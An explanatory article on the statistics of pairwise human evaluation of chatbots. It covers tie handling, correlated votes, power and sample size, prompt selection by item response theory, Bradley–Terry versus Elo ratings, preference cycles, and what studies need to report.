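In Zhang and colleagues' relevance test of DialoGPT, the reranked model got 2,871 votes, the human reply got 2,607, and 522 votes were neutral. The model's win rate depends on how the neutral votes are counted.

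| Treatment of ties | Model's win rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them in the total, but not as wins | 48% (2,871 of 6,000) | How often does a rater actively prefer the model's reply? |
| Drop them | 52.4% (2,871 of 5,478) | When a rater has a preference, how often is it for the model? |
| Count each as half a win | 52.2% (3,132 of 6,000) | How often would the model win if a coin toss settled every tie? |

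The chatbot's 48% is below half but higher than the human reply's share on the same basis, which is 43%. The other two figures are almost equal because ties were rare. If a chatbot instead had 360 wins, 240 losses and 400 ties, its win rate would be 60% with ties dropped and 56% with ties split. In the Bradley–Terry model, splitting the ties would reduce its lead in strength from 0.41 to 0.24.

Splitting ties treats each one as evidence that the two systems are equally good. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, using three sets of Chatbot Arena votes, 30% to 40% of which were ties. They updated the models' ratings after each vote and used them to predict the next result. Ignoring ties when updating the ratings improved the predictions slightly (by a relative 1.1% for Bradley–Terry ratings), even though the results being predicted still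 included ties. Ties were over a third more common on the easiest questions and on the most objective ones, but hardly more common between models with similar ratings.

A tie may therefore depend more on the conversation than on the chatbots. Two competent replies to "Hi!" will often tie, whoever wrote them. This does little to distort a ranking if every pair of systems is compared on the same contexts, because easy contexts then shrink all the gaps similarly. It matters more when one chatbot has answered mostly greetings and another mostly difficult questions.

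A single tie button also hides whether both replies were good or both were bad. In *Towards Credible Human Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialog Systems Using Interactive Setup* (Liu, Lange and colleagues, 2023), some crowdworkers could select every reply they found appropriate. For one pair of chatbots, they selected both replies in 14% of turns and neither in 6%. When they selected only one, the same chatbot won about 54% of the time, compared with 62% when other crowdworkers had to choose one. That difference could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues warn that a forced choice can exaggerate a small gap, but this would only happen if undecided raters tended to lean the same way. If they guessed at random, the win rate would move towards 50%.

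### Six hundred votes can be worth 375

COSMO won 55% of the votes against DailyDialog's human replies, with 200 items and three votes on each. If all 600 votes were independent, the standard error for two equally good systems would be 0.5/√600, or about 2.04 percentage points. COSMO's share would then be 2.45 standard errors above an even split, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 1.4% of the time.

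Three people who read the same two replies don't give three independent opinions. If COSMO happened to write an unusually good reply to one context, all three would probably vote for it. The usual correction divides the number of votes by

1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of votes per item and r is the correlation between two votes on the same item. Assume, purely for illustration, that r is 0.3. The divisor is then 1.6, so the 600 votes are worth 375 independent ones. The z value falls to 1.94, which just misses the usual 5% threshold.

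The real correlation may have been higher. Across all of COSMO's reply comparisons, the raters' Krippendorff's alpha was 0.5, although some of those comparisons were with much weaker chatbots, where raters agree more easily. If r were also 0.5 against the human replies, the 600 votes would be equivalent to 300 independent ones, and z would be 1.73. COSMO may well be better than the DailyDialog replies, but the evidence for its overall win is weaker than 600 independent votes would provide.

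The same problem affects DialoGPT. Zhang and colleagues report standard errors that almost exactly match those for 6,000 independent votes, so they did not account for each item having three votes. If r were 0.3, the reranked model's win on relevance would still be clear (z falls from about 3.6 to 2.8). Its win on human-likeness would be barely significant, and would no longer be significant if r were above about 0.38.

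### Resampling items and raters

Researchers who have the individual votes can use the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, instead of guessing the correlation. For a test like COSMO's, they draw 200 items at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and keep all three votes on each item they draw. They then calculate the win rate, repeat the process several thousand times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the win rates. They keep each item's votes together because drawing 600 separate votes would lose the correlation between them and make the range too narrow.

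Resampling items shows how much the result might change with different conversations. To see how much it might change with different people, researchers resample raters, keeping each person's votes together. This is especially important when a few people cast most of the votes, because even a slight preference for long replies has a large effect when the same person votes many times. Suppose that 10 raters cast 60 votes each and that two votes by the same rater have a correlation of 0.05. The divisor is 1 + 59 × 0.05, or 3.95, so their 600 votes are worth about 150 independent votes.

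A claim about people and conversations in general has to allow for variation among both raters and items. Researchers can resample items and raters together, which tends to give a slightly too wide uncertainty range, or fit a statistical model with separate terms for each item and each rater.

### Planning the number of votes

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power with a 5% threshold. If g is the distance between the true win rate and 50%, the number of independent votes they need is roughly

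n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / g²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a true win rate of 55%, g is 0.05 and n is about 780. The last two columns below assume three votes per item with a correlation of 0.3.

| True win rate | Independent votes | Correlated votes | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | 7,800 | 2,600 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,250 | 420 |
| 60% | 195 | 310 | 105 |

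Halving the gap takes four times as many votes. The table also shows that adding new conversations helps more than adding votes on old ones, since 780 items with one vote each would work as well as 1,250 votes on 420 items. But each new item may need a new human reply, and a test with one vote per item can't measure agreement between raters.

By this standard, COSMO's test was too small for the lead it found. If the true win rate was 55%, even a test with 600 independent votes had only a 69% chance of reaching significance, and one with 375 had about a 49% chance. Small tests also exaggerate the leads they detect. With 200 independent votes, a chatbot must win about 57% of them to reach significance, so if its true win rate is 55%, every significant win will overstate its lead.

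Liu and colleagues recommend choosing the smallest difference worth detecting and calculating the sample size before the test starts. They set that difference at 10 percentage points and calculated how many turns of live chat each format would need.

| Format | Turns needed |
|---|---|
| Two replies, choose one | 196 |
| Two replies, select all that are appropriate | 667 |
| Four replies, choose one | 430 |
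| Four replies, select all that are appropriate | 445 |
| One reply, appropriate or not | 126 |

The 196 turns are enough to detect a 10-point gap from 50%, as in a 60–40 split. In a forced choice, a 10-point gap between two chatbots is a 55–45 split, which takes about 780 turns to detect.

The calculation treats turns in the same conversation as independent. Liu and colleagues checked whether a chatbot chosen on one turn was more likely to win the next and found no consistent sign that it was, although ties did cluster in some conversations. Dependence could still matter, because the 199 forced choices in one of their comparisons came from only 20 conversations. Assuming a correlation of 0.1 between votes within a conversation, those 199 choices would carry about as much information as 105 independent ones, and the winner's 62% would still be significant. Repeated runs give better evidence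 than this adjustment. Liu and colleagues ran the comparison three times in each format, and the same chatbot won significantly every time.

Smith and colleagues have been criticised for collecting conversations until the results became significant. Checking repeatedly makes a false winner more likely. If two systems are equally good and a team tests the result five times, at equal intervals through its planned votes, and stops as soon as it is significant, it will announce a false winner about 14% of the time, instead of 5% with a single test at the end. Teams that want to stop early can use methods that set a stricter threshold for each check.

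Finding no significant difference between two systems doesn't show that they are equal. The 95% interval for plain DialoGPT's relevance score ran from about 5 points behind the human reply to level with it. Even if correlated votes would widen that interval somewhat, it supports a claim that the two were close. A test with 50 votes could also find no significant difference without ruling out a gap of 20 points.

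### Choosing prompts that separate chatbots

Researchers can collect fewer votes by dropping prompts that reveal little about which chatbot is better. *Item Response Theory for Efficient Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Sedoc and Ungar, 2020) adapts a method from school testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's usefulness at the same time. A pair of chatbots replaces the student, and a prompt replaces the exam question.

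Three raters compared the two replies to each prompt. The prompt's score was the number who preferred chatbot B minus the number who preferred chatbot A, so it ran from −3 to 3. The model gives the chance of a score of at least c as

P(score ≥ c) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(q − d)))

Here q is how much better B is than A, and d is the value of q at which the chance reaches one half. The prompt's discrimination, k, is how sharply the chance rises as q increases. A prompt with a high k reliably separates better chatbots from worse ones. If k is near zero, the result is much the same whichever chatbot is better.

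The best prompts depend on how good the chatbots are. "My name is David. What is my name?" can separate weak chatbots, but good ones will all get it right. A question about the purpose of being intelligent is more useful for comparing good chatbots, while weak ones may all reply "I don't know". Contexts such as "Was this useful to you?", "Yes" and "Ok" are no use for either group because almost any reply will do.

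Sedoc and Ungar had 200 hand-written prompts and 20 comparisons between systems. They repeatedly chose prompts using 19 of the comparisons and tested them on the one left out. The 100 most informative prompts gave the same standard error as all 200, while 100 random ones gave a noticeably larger error. They also cut another set from 1,000 prompts to 150 with little loss.

Choosing prompts that distinguish between chatbots is a good way to rank them cheaply, but those prompts no longer represent ordinary conversation. A chatbot that beats the human reply on 60% of them might win a different share in everyday use. A team that wants to estimate that share should keep a random sample of prompts. The chosen prompts also need updating as chatbots improve, and Sedoc and Ungar designed their method to allow this.

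### The human reply as a competitor

Researchers comparing several chatbots can include the human reply as one more competitor in the Bradley–Terry model. The model depends only on differences in strength, so they can fix the human reply's strength at zero. A positive strength then means that raters tend to prefer the chatbot's reply to the human one.

Suppose chatbot A beats the human reply 55% of the time and chatbot B beats it 60% of the time. Their strengths are the log-odds of those rates:

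a = ln(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20

b = ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.41

The gap between them is about 0.20, so the model predicts that B will beat A about 55% of the time (1/(1 + exp(−0.20)) ≈ 0.55), although nobody has compared them directly.

Now suppose raters do compare them and B wins only 45%. If each of the three comparisons has 600 independent votes, the prediction and the direct result would usually be within about 7 points of each other, so a 10-point difference is unlikely to be chance. The comparisons may have used different contexts or raters. If they used the same ones, a single strength doesn't describe these systems well. For example, A and B might both be friendly, which helps each of them against a terse human reply but not against each other.

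The model still produces a ranking by finding the strengths that make all the votes most likely. With these three results, it puts A slightly ahead of B and estimates that A beats the human reply 58% of the time and B 57%. In the votes themselves, raters chose A over the human reply 55% of the time and B 60%. The comparison between A and B, which includes no human reply, has reversed which chatbot appears to do better against people. A paper that makes a claim about human replies should therefore report the direct win rates as well as the fitted strengths.

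### Rankings that go in circles

Sometimes no order fits the votes at all. Suppose three raters each have a clear ranking of two chatbots and a human reply.

| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants warmth | A | B | Human |
| Wants practical advice | B | Human | A |
| Wants a joke | Human | A | B |

Suppose chatbot A beats chatbot B by two votes to one, B beats the human by two to one, and the human beats A by two to one. This is the Condorcet paradox. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out that three people are enough to produce it, and that no set of scores can represent the result. The Bradley–Terry model would give all three competitors the same strength and predict a 50% win rate in every pair, although the winner of each pair got 67% of the votes.

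One person's choices can also go in a circle. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) says this happens when different qualities decide different comparisons. A rater might choose the warmer of two replies when the difference in warmth is obvious, and otherwise choose the more specific one. Given three replies, each a little cooler and a little more specific than the one before, this rater would choose the second over the first and the third over the second, but the first over the third, because the difference in warmth between those two is obvious.

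Language models used as judges can also make circular choices. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that these choices, which researchers usually treat as noise, can come from a mix of several consistent rankings.

Sedoc and Ungar found that a chatbot called Cakechat was better than a model trained on Twitter, and that a model trained on film subtitles was better than Cakechat by a nearly significant margin. The subtitle model should have beaten the Twitter model easily, but raters found the two about equal. Sedoc and Ungar suggest that Cakechat and the Twitter model were easier to compare because both were trained on Twitter. The mismatch is a little over two standard errors, which is suggestive if a study compares only three systems, but much less so if it includes many sets of three.

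If a circle persists with more votes, the researcher should publish the table of direct results without naming an overall winner. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* also reports that identifying the types of rater in a mixed group requires rankings of at least three replies rather than separate pairwise votes. Asking some raters to rank all the replies to the same context would show whether they form groups like those in the table.

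### Elo and the order of the votes

Many leaderboards use Elo ratings, which come from chess. Apart from the scale, they differ from Bradley–Terry strengths in how they are calculated. Elo processes one vote at a time and updates a system's rating with

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a tie. The expected result is the chance of winning that the current ratings imply, and K controls the size of each rating change.

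Suppose A and B both start with an Elo rating of 1,000, K is 32, and each wins five votes against the other. If A's five wins come first, A finishes at about 975 and B at about 1,025. If B's wins come first, the ratings are reversed. The Bradley–Terry model uses all the votes at once, so it rates the two as equal in either case.

Elo gives recent games more weight, which suits a chess player who is improving but not a chatbot that stays fixed. LMSYS began with Elo but found the ratings too variable (*Chatbot Arena*, 2023). The team first averaged the ratings over 1,000 random orderings of the votes, then switched to Bradley–Terry. The ranking barely changed, but the new uncertainty ranges better reflected how many votes each model had. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) add in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that, if models have true strengths, ratings fitted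 to all the votes settle on them, while ratings updated vote by vote never do.

*Elo Uncovered* (2023) also found that Elo scores for language models depend on the order of the votes and on K. A paper that uses Elo should therefore report K and average the scores over many orderings, though for a finished set of votes it is simpler to fit the Bradley–Terry model. LMSYS kept calling its scores "Arena Elo" after switching to Bradley–Terry, so the label can mislead.

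Bradley–Terry assumes that each competitor stays the same, but companies can change a chatbot without changing its name. LMSYS found that the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored about 50 points higher than the June version. Part of the gap may have come from changes in who was voting, so the team put the older version back on the site to compare the two directly.

### Many questions, one headline

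If a team compares two equally good systems on ten questions whose answers are independent, at least one question will show a false significant difference about 40% of the time. Answers to related questions are usually correlated, which lowers that figure, but reporting only the best result is still misleading.

COSMO's raters answered four questions. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest one for testing several questions, divides the 5% threshold by four, giving 1.25%. COSMO's 55% overall preference, with a probability of 1.4%, narrowly fails this threshold even if all the votes were independent. Its 57% for sounding natural passes, and would still pass with a correlation of 0.3 between votes on the same item. The correction is too strict when the answers are closely related, and unnecessary for one main question that the team named in advance.

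Researchers have just as much freedom in choosing the calculation. Smith and colleagues calculated the win rate for the longer-reply version of BlenderBot in four ways from the same preference votes.

| Calculation | Win rate |
|---|---|
| All turns | 63% |
| Leaving out the first turn | 67% |
| Leaving out the first turn, with extra weight for one-sided conversations | 72% |
| Leaving out the first turn, counting conversations won | 74% |

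They then used the last of these to compare rating methods because it separated the chatbots best. This is reasonable for finding out how sensitive each method can be, and they published all four figures. But a company that did the same to advertise its chatbot, and published only the 74%, would be choosing the calculation because it gave the result the company wanted.

Excluding data can also affect the ranking. Liu and colleagues removed 26% of their conversations and 32% of their turns, including every first turn, before analysis. They had good reasons, such as raters who always picked the first reply, and they report what they removed. Readers can't judge filtering on that scale unless the researchers describe it and report whether they chose the rules before seeing the results.

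A reader needs the following to check a claim that a chatbot beats the human reply:

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Wins, losses and ties for every pair and question | Readers can calculate the win rate with any treatment of ties |
| Numbers of items, raters and votes, and the most votes by one person | A few items or people may have decided the result |
| A 95% range, and whether it allows for items, raters or both | Correlated votes make a simple range too narrow |
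| The planned sample size and the rule for stopping | The team may have stopped when its system was ahead |
| Every question asked, in full, with the main one marked | The headline may be the best of many results |
| Votes removed, and when the team chose the rules | Filtering can favour one side |
| Direct win rates as well as fitted strengths, with any terms for order or style | The model may hide a circle or alter the comparison with people |
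| The chatbot's exact version and settings, and who wrote the human replies | Either competitor could be different next time |

Most of this fits in a short appendix. Better still, the team can publish the individual votes, each with an anonymous rater code, the item, the question, the order of the replies and the choice. Other researchers can then split ties differently, resample by rater or look for circular preferences without paying for a new test.
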